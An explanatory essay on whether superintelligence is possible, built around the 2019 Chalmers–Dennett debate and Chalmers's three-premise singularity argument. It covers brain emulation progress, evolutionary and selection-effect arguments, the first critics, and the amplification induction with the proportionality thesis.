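# Is superintelligence possible? Dennett, Chalmers and the evidence on greater-than-human intelligence

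## The question, the two philosophers and the terms

Superintelligence is intelligence far beyond that of the most intelligent human. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s over whether a machine could have it. On 9 March 2019, two philosophers of mind, David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, discussed the question before more than 1,200 people at Pioneer Works, a centre for art and science in Brooklyn. The editor John Brockman moderated, and in April he published the transcript on his website, Edge, as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019).

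Chalmers put himself "on the side of possible". He asked the audience to picture a space of possible minds, in which the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived fill only a tiny corner. Machine learning and artificial evolution already let computers reach other parts of that space. He expected the largest step to come once AI systems design other AI systems, with each generation better at this than the last, and he thought the process could end in systems that "stand to us as we stand to, say, a mouse". He did not expect this to happen within fifty years.

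Dennett replied that he disagreed with almost nothing Chalmers had said, then turned to the word "possible". A bridge across the Atlantic is possible, he said, but nobody will build one, even in a thousand years. He thought many imagined AI projects were likewise possible in principle but not worth doing. His most emphatic "possible in principle", though, was about conscious AI, not superintelligence. His view that superintelligence is possible has to be inferred from his general agreement with Chalmers, which he never withdrew. At the end, he remarked that he and Chalmers agreed more than he had expected.

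Dennett and Chalmers disagreed about whether people will, or should, build machines that pursue goals on their own. Both had granted that superintelligence was possible, so neither spent long arguing for it. Chalmers had made the full argument in a paper published nine years earlier.

Chalmers, of New York University, is best known for naming the "hard problem" of consciousness, the problem of why physical processes in a brain come with experience. He did his doctorate in an AI laboratory under the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Dennett taught at Tufts University from 1971 until retiring at the end of 2022. He wrote *Consciousness Explained* and worked with the roboticist Rodney Brooks on Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. He died on 19 April 2024 (*Daniel Dennett, Tufts professor emeritus and renowned philosopher, passes away at 82*, The Tufts Daily, 2024). The two men had argued about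 consciousness for more than twenty years, and they agreed to leave that disagreement out of the Brooklyn debate.

### From Good's machine to three levels of AI

The idea of machines designing better machines goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 article, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He had described the same mechanism in 1959 without giving it that name. In 1951, Alan Turing had thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as Muehlhauser notes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012).

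Good's definition has a single threshold. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, replaced it with three levels:

- *Human-level AI* is an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human. Chalmers writes simply "AI".
- *Greater-than-human AI* is an artificial system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Chalmers writes "AI+".
- *Superintelligence* is an artificial system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers writes "AI++".

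Human-level AI has to match only an average person, so a machine could reach that level and still have to surpass the whole upper half of the human range before it counted as greater-than-human. The mouse in the definition of superintelligence is an analogy and gives no unit of measurement. Uziel Awret, who edited a journal symposium on the paper, restated the definition with ants in place of mice without changing the argument. The comparison does convey that a machine only slightly more intelligent than Einstein would not qualify as superintelligent.

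Chalmers added some rules for borderline cases. He did not count a machine as more intelligent than a person if it thought in exactly the same way, only faster. He fixed the human baseline at today's level, so people cannot raise it by improving themselves. A person whose thinking ran partly on a brain implant would count as an artificial system, and so could in theory qualify as greater-than-human AI.

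Other definitions of "superintelligence" require much less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt its development, means AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", a definition quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. This is close to Good's machine, and a system could meet it while exceeding humans by far less than humans exceed mice. The definition in a September 2026 bill from US lawmakers Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is broader still. It includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that its makers could easily modify to do so. This is roughly what Chalmers calls human-level AI.

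The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the term most loosely. This executive order of 29 September tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but keeps the existing legal definition of AI. That definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, which would include a program that recommends films. Nobody disputes that superintelligence in this sense is possible, and it has no bearing on what Chalmers and Dennett were discussing.

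### Intelligence as what a system can do

In Brooklyn, Chalmers offered a working definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve a very wide range of goals. AlphaGo, the program from the company DeepMind that outplayed the best humans at the board game Go, doesn't meet this definition because it had only one goal, though it was extremely good at reaching it.

In the 2010 paper, Chalmers also stipulates that he is measuring intelligence only by the physical outputs a system produces or is disposed to produce, whatever is going on inside it. He adopted this rule to avoid objections from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who had argued that a machine could reproduce everything a person does and still lack a mind. If they are right, a machine that produced better science than any human laboratory would not understand its results, but those results would change the world just as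 much. Chalmers thinks his conclusion is interesting enough even if it applies only to behaviour.

Dennett and Chalmers agreed that the question of superintelligence is separate from the question of consciousness. Dennett told the Brooklyn audience that there can be very intelligent systems "that are not conscious in any interesting way". Chalmers doubted that a machine would need consciousness to have goals and the power to achieve them.

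All these definitions depend on the assumption, which Chalmers states openly, that there is such a thing as intelligence and that one can compare quite different systems by how much of it they have. Without this assumption, "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" has no clear meaning. Chalmers knew that many researchers reject the assumption, and in the same paper he sketched a version of the argument that does not need it.

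### Four questions that sound like one

"Is superintelligence possible?" can mean at least four things. Someone may be asking whether it is possible in principle, meaning that no law of nature or logic rules it out; whether it is possible in practice, with methods and resources that people or their machines could actually have; whether anyone is likely to build it; or whether it is likely to come fast. Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the next.

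The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked out the theory of a program called the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. The design is sound in theory, but when Schmidhuber offered it as a route to an intelligence explosion, Chalmers wrote in *The Singularity: A Reply* that the large gap between the theory and the working versions gave him pause.

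What people are likely to build depends on what they decide to do, as well as on what is possible. Sanders and Casar's bill, which has not become law, would forbid any person or company to develop superintelligence. If such a ban held everywhere, superintelligence might never be built, even though it remained feasible. Some developers also make this distinction. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving", and in the same post urged the industry to stop assuming that it is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

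Superintelligence could be likely to be built and still be decades away. Rodriguez and Cox describe a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and can check each other's compliance. Superintelligence still arrives, but in 2040, after a decade of deliberate delay. "Fast" can mean either that human-level AI arrives early or that superintelligence follows it quickly. The blog post *My AI Opinions*, from Astral Codex Ten, treats the gap between the two as a separate problem. Machines that improve themselves would shorten the gap, while it would be lengthened by shortages of computing power and by training data that help a system improve within the human range more than beyond it.

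Anything people build must be possible in practice, and anything possible in practice is possible in principle. Evidence of real progress towards superintelligence is therefore also evidence that it is possible, while a failed forecast is only weak evidence against it. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't affect whether his reasoning about machine designers is sound.

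The distinction between "cannot" and "will not" is less sharp than the list suggests. Dennett said nobody will bridge the Atlantic because it would cost too much and would be foolish. People could be able to build the bridge and decline because it is foolish, but a high enough cost starts to look like an inability to build it. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that a shortage of resources might count as either.

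### The outline of Chalmers's argument

Chalmers argues for more than bare possibility. His conclusion is that there will be superintelligence unless something gets in the way, and he reaches it from three premises:

1. The *equivalence premise*: there will be human-level AI, before long, absent defeaters.
2. The *extension premise*: if there is human-level AI, there will be greater-than-human AI, soon after, absent defeaters.
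3. The *amplification premise*: if there is greater-than-human AI, there will be superintelligence, soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He deliberately chose looser timescales than most advocates of an intelligence explosion would, so that the argument would not depend on anyone's forecast. He supports the equivalence premise by appealing to the possibility of simulating a brain and to the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The extension premise rests on the claim that human-level AI will come from an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to make more intelligent systems. The amplification premise is a stricter version of Good's reasoning, in which each designer in a chain makes a better one.

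A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers mentions disasters, active prevention and disinclination. If the term covered anything that might prevent superintelligence, his conclusion that there will be superintelligence unless there are defeaters would be trivially true. Because the definition is narrower than that, a critic who thinks that machine intelligence must level off just above the human range cannot call that limit a defeater and has to reject a premise instead.

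Dennett's position in Brooklyn is consistent with this argument. If people decline to build superintelligence because it is a bad idea, that is disinclination, which the argument allows for. He could accept all three premises and still expect superintelligence never to exist.

### How the first critics divided

In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published two special issues of commentaries on Chalmers's paper. In *Introduction*, Awret (2012) traces the project to a party at a consciousness conference in Tucson two years before, where he and Chalmers agreed that the topic would suit a symposium. Most of the 26 contributions came from philosophers and AI researchers, and the rest came from an economist, a physicist, a neuroscientist and several others. In his reply, Chalmers sorted the contributions by their attitude to an intelligence explosion.

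| Attitude, as Chalmers read it | Articles | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Think an intelligence explosion likely | about 4 | Hutter, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Tipler |
| Lean that way, or discuss it sympathetically | about 11 | Blackmore, Broderick, Corabi and Schneider, Dainton, Goertzel, McCorduck, Shanahan, Steinhart, Shulman and Bostrom, Voorhees, Yampolskiy |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | Dennett, Hanson, Prinz |
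| Wholly sceptical | about 7 | Aleksander, Bringsjord, Greenfield, Heylighen, McDermott, Nunn, Plotnitsky |

These add up to 25, leaving out an article about consciousness by the philosopher Richard Brown, whom Chalmers did not place. The count is a poor guide to expert opinion, because the editors invited many of the authors and the others chose to submit. It also shows who thought an intelligence explosion likely, which is a stronger claim than that superintelligence is possible. It is more telling that, by Chalmers's account, only three of the seven sceptics, Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky, engaged with the argument itself in detail.

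Only a small part of Dennett's article supports counting him among the mild sceptics. Most of it is an attack on Chalmers's view of consciousness, and according to Awret's summary, Dennett sets the intelligence explosion aside altogether. Chalmers found one concrete objection in the article, that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be too human-centred to trust. He replied that Dennett had given no reason to deny any of the three premises.

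## Arguments that human-level intelligence can be built and then surpassed

Chalmers's first premise is that there will be human-level AI. He gives two arguments for it, one from the brain and one from evolution. Either would be enough on its own, so a critic has to answer both.

### The emulation argument

To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail that the simulation behaves in roughly the same way. Chalmers argues as follows:

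1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine, within centuries.
3. If we emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body seems to be a machine in this sense. A critic who denies that the brain is one has to hold that something non-physical, which nobody could build or simulate, changes what the brain does. This is a strong form of Descartes's dualism. Chalmers has some sympathy for milder forms, which concern only consciousness. He sees little evidence for the strong form but doesn't consider the matter closed.

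Other critics accept that the brain is a physical system but deny that it works like a computer. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue this, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the brain does not work by manipulating symbols according to rules. According to Awret, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield also thinks the brain is non-computational. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a conventional computer. If brains depend on some unusual physical process, engineers could build a device that uses it.

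The second premise has more serious opponents. Chalmers supports it by claiming that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and therefore can simulate any machine made of them. Arkady Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, denies this and adds that the brain may be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers answered with what he admitted were "seat-of-the-pants estimates" of how long it would take. He allowed one century for simulating cells, their connections and how those connections change with experience. He allowed a second century for whatever else inside neurons or in the brain's overall layout turns out to matter, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

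Gerald Edelman, a Nobel laureate who directed the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, made a related objection in IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*. He said that each brain is unique and constantly changing, and that the same stimulus never produces the same set of signals twice. The variability matters little, because an emulation only has to match the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour, and a real brain doesn't repeat itself exactly either. The constant change is a harder problem, because an emulation must copy the brain's wiring and then keep rewiring itself as a living brain does.

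The third premise is close to being true by definition, since a good emulation behaves like a person and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. Searle and Block object that the emulation might still have no mind. In Searle's best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters and produces sensible answers he doesn't understand. Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation. In these examples, both grant that the outward performance is as good as a person's, which is all that Chalmers needs here. Block's machine is also a poor analogy for an emulation, because it looks up its answers, whereas an emulation would copy the internal processes a brain uses to produce them. Chalmers believes that a copy of those processes would have understanding too.

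### Understanding, bodies and culture

Three of the sceptics in the 2012 symposium thought Chalmers had left out something essential to human intelligence. Greenfield thought it was understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thought it was having a body in an environment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn thought it was culture. Heylighen argued that a brain does not simply process symbols and cannot be separated from its surroundings. He expected an AI confined to a virtual world to be much less capable, partly because hundreds of millions of years of evolution have refined our senses beyond what anyone could simulate.

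Chalmers replied that he had never equated intelligence with information processing. Anyone who prefers to equate it with understanding can use that word in the argument instead, and the premises remain as plausible. If bodies and culture are essential, builders can supply them by giving the AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or by simulating a body and a society along with the brain.

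This reply rebuts the claim that human-level AI is impossible, but it implies that building one may take much more than copying a brain. A simulated person who needed a simulated childhood among other simulated people would require far more computing power than a simulated brain alone. The embodiment objection is therefore better evidence that human-level AI would be expensive and slow to build than that it is impossible. To show that it is impossible, a critic would have to name something about bodies or cultures that no artificial system could have, and by Chalmers's account none of the three critics did.

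### How far brain emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into recording the brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and building computer models. Mapping has advanced quickly. In the early 1970s, biologists spent about two years trying to map the connections of a worm with just over 300 neurons by computer, then gave up and traced them by hand with coloured pens. In September 2026, the Janelia Research Campus and Google finished a wiring map, or connectome, of a male fruit fly's brain with more than 300 million connections, according to International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. AI did most of the reconstruction of the neurons from images of thin slices. Another team had already mapped a female's brain.

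In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, demonstrated a software copy of a fly's wiring, with 139,255 neurons and about fifty million connections. The copy controlled a simulated body that walked, turned and groomed its antennae, and none of these movements were recordings. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the model, in which each neuron simply adds up incoming signals, lets the total leak away over time, and fires if the total gets high enough. The result supports the emulation argument, because a crude model of a neuron, combined with an accurate map of the wiring, produced recognisable behaviour. But the simulated fly cannot form memories, because nothing in the model changes the connections. A human emulation with the same defect could not learn a new job or remember the start of a long conversation, so it would not count as human-level AI.

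The largest simulations of mammal brains have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, and planned to present it in November 2025. They built it from databases of cell types and connections rather than a complete map of one animal, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the simulation and co-wrote the 2025 survey, said it gave the team confidence that much larger models were achievable. The simulation is evidence that computers can handle the scale, but not that the result would behave like a mouse.

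A complete mouse map would cover about 70 million neurons. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that making one could take 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading alone, plus $200 million to $300 million for imaging. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now puts it at about five years and $100 million, a saving of more than 98 per cent. The essay attributes this to three inventions:

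- a polymer that swells brain tissue to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can pick out the connections;
- protein labels that light up each neuron in its own colour;
- Google software that checks the tracing automatically.

The essay's author, who in 2023 found the idea of brain emulation absurd, now thinks a human emulation likely within a few decades.

A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's. In November 2026, Stanford researchers announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on data that they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or would be useful. Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable* makes the more general point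 that understanding how a brain works takes far more than mapping it. Chalmers thinks a team could copy the brain by brute force without understanding it first, then work out the theory by experimenting on the copy. The team would still have to know which details to copy, and the fly that cannot remember shows that the wiring alone leaves out something important.

So the second premise is better supported now than when Chalmers wrote. No one has emulated a whole mammalian brain, or built any brain emulation that learns as the original did, but research since 2010 has revealed no barrier in principle.

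### The evolutionary argument and the problem of luck

Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight. Chalmers infers that people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already compared the case to flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane.

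Chalmers's first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". A critic must then argue that evolution had supernatural help or enormous luck or, as Plotnitsky does, that it relied on a history too long and complicated for engineers to match.

The most careful treatment of the argument is *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* by Shulman and Bostrom (2012), who are sympathetic to it. They distinguish two ways of using it. One is to rerun evolution on a computer. They estimate that the world's insects have about 10²⁴ neurons in total, and they allow 10²⁵ for all animals. To simulate that many neurons for a billion years and finish within one year, a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed each neuron is. The fastest computer of the time managed 10¹⁶, and a century of steady hardware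 progress would not have produced one fast enough.

Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed, since evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Much of it involved things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding this waste would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. They doubted that the reduction would be enough.

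The argument can also be made without rerunning evolution. If a blind process found intelligence, then intelligence cannot be very hard to find, and clever engineers should find it by some route of their own. But evolution may have been lucky. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets that have life. The inhabitants of that planet would still see that evolution had produced them. Every evolved civilisation would see the same, however hard the process was, so it seems we can't infer anything about the difficulty from our own existence. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

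Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence that many people exist. This makes tails a hundred times more likely than heads before you look at your room number. Seeing that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels that effect, so the probability of heads is one half.

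The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly supports the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. Chalmers leans towards the assumption. But it settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence, and it has other consequences that are hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are.

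Under the self-sampling assumption alone, we need evidence that the selection effect could not have produced. Our existence guarantees that each necessary step happened once in our own ancestry, but not that anything similar happened elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use separately. So did crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolving a fairly clever animal from a simple nervous system therefore apparently does not take astronomical luck.

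There are gaps in this evidence. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same source, so it says nothing about how lucky that source was. And no other lineage has reached the human level, which leaves room for one very hard step at the end. (Humans may also have closed off the opportunity for others by driving rivals extinct.)

The timing of human evolution gives separate evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. If someone has an hour to pick a series of locks, and several would each normally take far longer than that, then in successful attempts those locks will open at roughly even intervals, with about one interval left at the end. Life on Earth has about 1.1 billion years left of a habitable period of some 5.5 billion, so humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through. If evolution had needed seven comparably hard steps, only about 0.8⁷, or 21 per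 cent, of the planets that succeeded would have done so this early. Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely, and at most one is likely to have come in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. A few steps could still each be extremely improbable, though, and the physicist Brandon Carter used the same timing to argue that intelligent life is rare.

The implications for AI depend on when the hard steps in the evolution of intelligence occurred. If they came before nervous systems, perhaps at the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can skip them, since a computer needs neither. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that, on balance, selection effects weaken the argument, but not severely.

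Chalmers accepted that the worries about complexity and selection effects were serious enough to give the evolutionary argument "a secondary role". The emulation argument does not depend on how likely brains were to evolve, because they now exist and one can study and copy them. He added that he needs only one sound argument for the premise.

### Extendible methods

Chalmers argues that AI will not stop at the human level, because people will probably create human-level AI by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve. If they do, then almost by definition greater-than-human AI will come soon after, unless defeaters prevent it. The argument depends on whether the method will be extendible.

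Some methods of creating human-level intelligence cannot be improved to produce greater intelligence. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but getting better at conceiving them does not make the children more intelligent. Emulation has the same limitation, because improving an already accurate copy of a brain only makes it a more faithful copy of the same mind. The argument that best supports the first premise therefore does not directly support the second. Chalmers thinks emulation would help indirectly, because researchers could modify the emulated brains, learn from them how thinking works, or have large groups of them design AI by other means.

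Developers can improve a system in different ways depending on whether they build it by direct programming, machine learning or artificial evolution. A programmer can improve almost any program. In machine learning, developers write a procedure that forms the system from data or experience, so they can improve the procedure or run it for longer. In artificial evolution, they can adjust how they select and vary the candidates, then run more generations. The New Atlantis, reporting on a talk by Chalmers, wrote that he considered simulated evolution the most plausible route. In his paper, he expressed doubt only about whether direct programming would be the method that succeeds.

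Machine learning has come closer to human-level AI than any other approach. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose developers set billions of numerical values by training instead of writing the rules by hand. They have extended this method many times with larger networks, more data, more computing power and better training procedures. In 2010, it was a guess that human-level AI would come from an extendible method. The success of machine learning has made that guess much more plausible, though a method that has been easy to improve up to a given level might become hard to improve beyond it.

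Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, argued that no method can be extended without limit, and that hardware breakthroughs are too irregular to rely on. Chalmers answered that this step needs only a small, finite extension. "Small" somewhat understates the distance, since the extension has to cover the whole upper half of the human range. But the distance is still finite, and McDermott gave no reason to think that every method would reach its limit before covering it.

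Another AI researcher, Igor Aleksander, argued that designing something more intelligent than ourselves would require complete knowledge of our own minds. Machine learning is good evidence against this. Developers routinely train systems whose inner workings they do not understand, and some of these systems beat their developers at the task they were trained to do.

### Whether humans are at the top

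The remaining objection to the second premise is that intelligence can't go higher than ours, or that we have no way to get there. Humans might be about as intelligent as anything can be. Or we might be at a local peak, where every small change to a mind like ours makes it worse, even though better minds that are very different from ours are possible.

Differences among people count against both claims. Many people exceed average human intelligence with brains of the same basic design, so the average can't be the maximum. Chalmers adds that the range from mice through apes and ordinary people to Einstein shows how much intelligence can vary, and that nothing suggests Einstein was near the upper limit. Average IQ scores also rose by about three points a decade over much of the twentieth century, although that may partly reflect changes in how people approach tests.

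Genetics makes it unlikely that the most intelligent people have reached the upper limit of intelligence. Inherited differences in test scores come from thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and no one has the favourable version of all of them. In a 2014 paper, Shulman and Bostrom estimated the gain from implanting whichever of a couple's embryos had the highest predicted IQ. They assumed that predictions for one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten would then be about 11.5 points above the batch average, and the best of a hundred about 19 points above it. Choosing one embryo in ten for ten generations could add up to 130 points, though they expected the true figure to be lower because the gains would shrink.

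These figures assume much better genetic prediction than was available in 2014, and nobody knows what a score far above the present human range would mean, since IQ tests rank people against one another. Chalmers would not class the resulting people as AI, because they would be wholly biological. But if recombining variants that people already carry would produce minds beyond the current range, then human intelligence is not at a local peak, because small steps could raise it.

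Evolution also probably did not select for maximum intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that greater intelligence often requires more energy and a longer childhood, and that it is less useful to an animal with a short life. Selection stops favouring it once the disadvantages outweigh the benefits. Human brains may well be close to the best compromise for a primate that had to find its own food and survive birth, but those constraints don't apply to a data centre.

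Designers also do not have to proceed by small steps, as evolution does. Chalmers contrasts evolution's hill-climbing with "hill-leaping", in which a designer spots a promising kind of mind that differs from existing ones and builds it directly. He thinks even hill-climbing is unlikely to reach a dead end, because minds can vary in so many respects that some small change will probably still be an improvement.

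Higher levels of intelligence could also be possible but beyond what humans can create. Chalmers finds this implausible, since our limit as designers would have to fall exactly where we could build our equals and nothing better. McDermott, who had doubts about the argument, agreed that it would be surprising if the least intelligence needed to start a civilisation were also the most that is possible.

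## The amplification argument from greater-than-human AI to superintelligence

A machine slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent human would satisfy Chalmers's second premise but fall far short of superintelligence. His third premise, the amplification premise, is meant to get from there to superintelligence. It relies on Good's reasoning about machine designers. If humans build a machine that is better at design than they are, it can design a machine more intelligent than any they could have built, including itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and so on.

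This shows only that each machine can improve on the last, not by how much. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who pointed out that a system might improve itself infinitely many times while its total gain stayed within a fixed bound. Chalmers deals with this by setting a minimum size for each improvement.

### The induction

Call the first greater-than-human system AI₁ and its creator, which may be a human or a machine, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ (delta). Chalmers counts one system as "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. For each later step, AIₙ₊₁ is a system that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. He then argues:

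1. If there is greater-than-human AI, there is an AI₁.
2. For every n above zero, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be superintelligence.
4. So if there is greater-than-human AI, then absent defeaters there will be superintelligence.

Premise 1 is true by definition, because "AI₁" is just the name for the first such system. The conclusion follows from the premises by mathematical induction. Premise 3 is open to the objection that even an unlimited number of steps might not add up to the gap between greater-than-human AI and superintelligence. Chalmers rules this out by treating δ as a ratio, such as 10 per cent, and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times, so that enough steps will always reach it.

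Chalmers derives premise 2 from three claims. Two are true by definition: AIₙ is more intelligent than its creator, and absent defeaters it will use its capacity to create intelligent systems. The other, a claim about the world, is that if AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁, then AIₙ can create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AIₙ₋₁ can create. Since AIₙ₋₁ created AIₙ, AIₙ must be able to create a system at least δ more intelligent than itself.

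This claim depends on the *proportionality thesis*, the idea that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Nearly everything else in the induction is definition or logic. Anyone who accepts that there will be greater-than-human AI, but thinks progress would stop short of superintelligence even without defeaters, has to reject this thesis.

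Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, provided that people can build a greater-than-human system of that type and that each such system can produce a better one of the same type. It also needs to hold for only one value of δ and a limited number of generations, perhaps a hundred. The chain might even start below the human level if some less intelligent system could improve itself, though Chalmers thinks humans are the clearest case of a system that could start it.

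### Steady gains and shrinking gains

If each system is more intelligent than its creator by the same percentage, the sequence eventually reaches superintelligence, however small that percentage is. Suppose that superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence and that the sequence starts at the human level. With gains of 10 per cent, the 48th generation reaches 97 times the human level and the 49th about 107 times. Gains of 1 per cent would take 463 generations, and doublings would take seven.

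Chalmers also considers what would happen if each gain were half the size of the last, so that a 10 per cent improvement led to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The first system would be 1.1 times as intelligent as its creator, and the next three would reach 1.155, 1.184 and 1.199 times the creator's level. The improvements would continue forever, but no system would exceed about 1.214 times that level.

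McDermott (2012) used a series of this kind in *Response to The Singularity by David Chalmers*, calling the argument unsound because increases "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series. Each system in the chain must exceed its creator by at least δ, which doesn't shrink. If δ is 10 per cent, a system only 5 per cent better than its creator does not count as the next in the chain.

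The reply shows that the argument is valid, but McDermott can make the same point against premise 2. If real gains shrink, eventually no next system will meet the definition. McDermott thought they would shrink because no method of building AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that this step doesn't depend on extending any one method, since he expects more intelligent systems to keep inventing new ones. Perhaps they will, but they would have to do so quickly enough to stop the gains from shrinking, and the proportionality thesis is about whether they could.

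However, the limit could be high. If each gain were 98 per cent as large as the one before, the gains would shrink exponentially and the total would approach a limit of about 130 times the starting level.

| Size of each gain relative to the one before | First three gains | Level after three generations | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.33 times the start | No limit |
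| 98% | 10%, 9.8%, 9.6% | 1.32 times | About 130 times |
| 95% | 10%, 9.5%, 9.0% | 1.31 times | About 7 times |
| 50% | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 1.18 times | About 1.21 times |

McDermott would therefore have to show that the gains shrink fast, not merely that they shrink, to rule out superintelligence. Chalmers's case has a similar weakness, since we could infer little from a few successful generations about where the process ends. After three generations, the top three rows of the table are spaced about one percentage point apart, which is too little for any existing intelligence test to detect.

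In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recast the proportionality thesis as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The pile's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. When k is below one, any burst of neutrons dies away. In Fermi's pile, k reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. For AI, the corresponding number is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

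Yudkowsky set out a case for a k below one. In many computing problems, performance rises only with the logarithm of the effort. If returns follow this pattern, a machine that puts in 1,000 units of work gets back log₁₀(1,000), or 3, units of improvement. When it adds those 3 to its effort and tries again, it gets back log₁₀(1,003), or about 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. Yudkowsky defends the possibility of a rapid intelligence explosion, but he concedes that Fermi understood uranium better than anyone understands how hard it is to improve a mind.

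### The choice of scale

All these percentages assume a numerical scale of intelligence. Chalmers points out that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaling of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. Suppose that three successive systems score 100, 110 and 121, each 10 per cent above the last. The base-ten logarithms of these scores are 2, 2.041 and 2.083. Each system now adds the same 0.041, so the percentage gains shrink towards zero as the scores rise. The proportionality thesis is therefore true on the original scale but false on the logarithmic one, even though both rank the machines in the same order.

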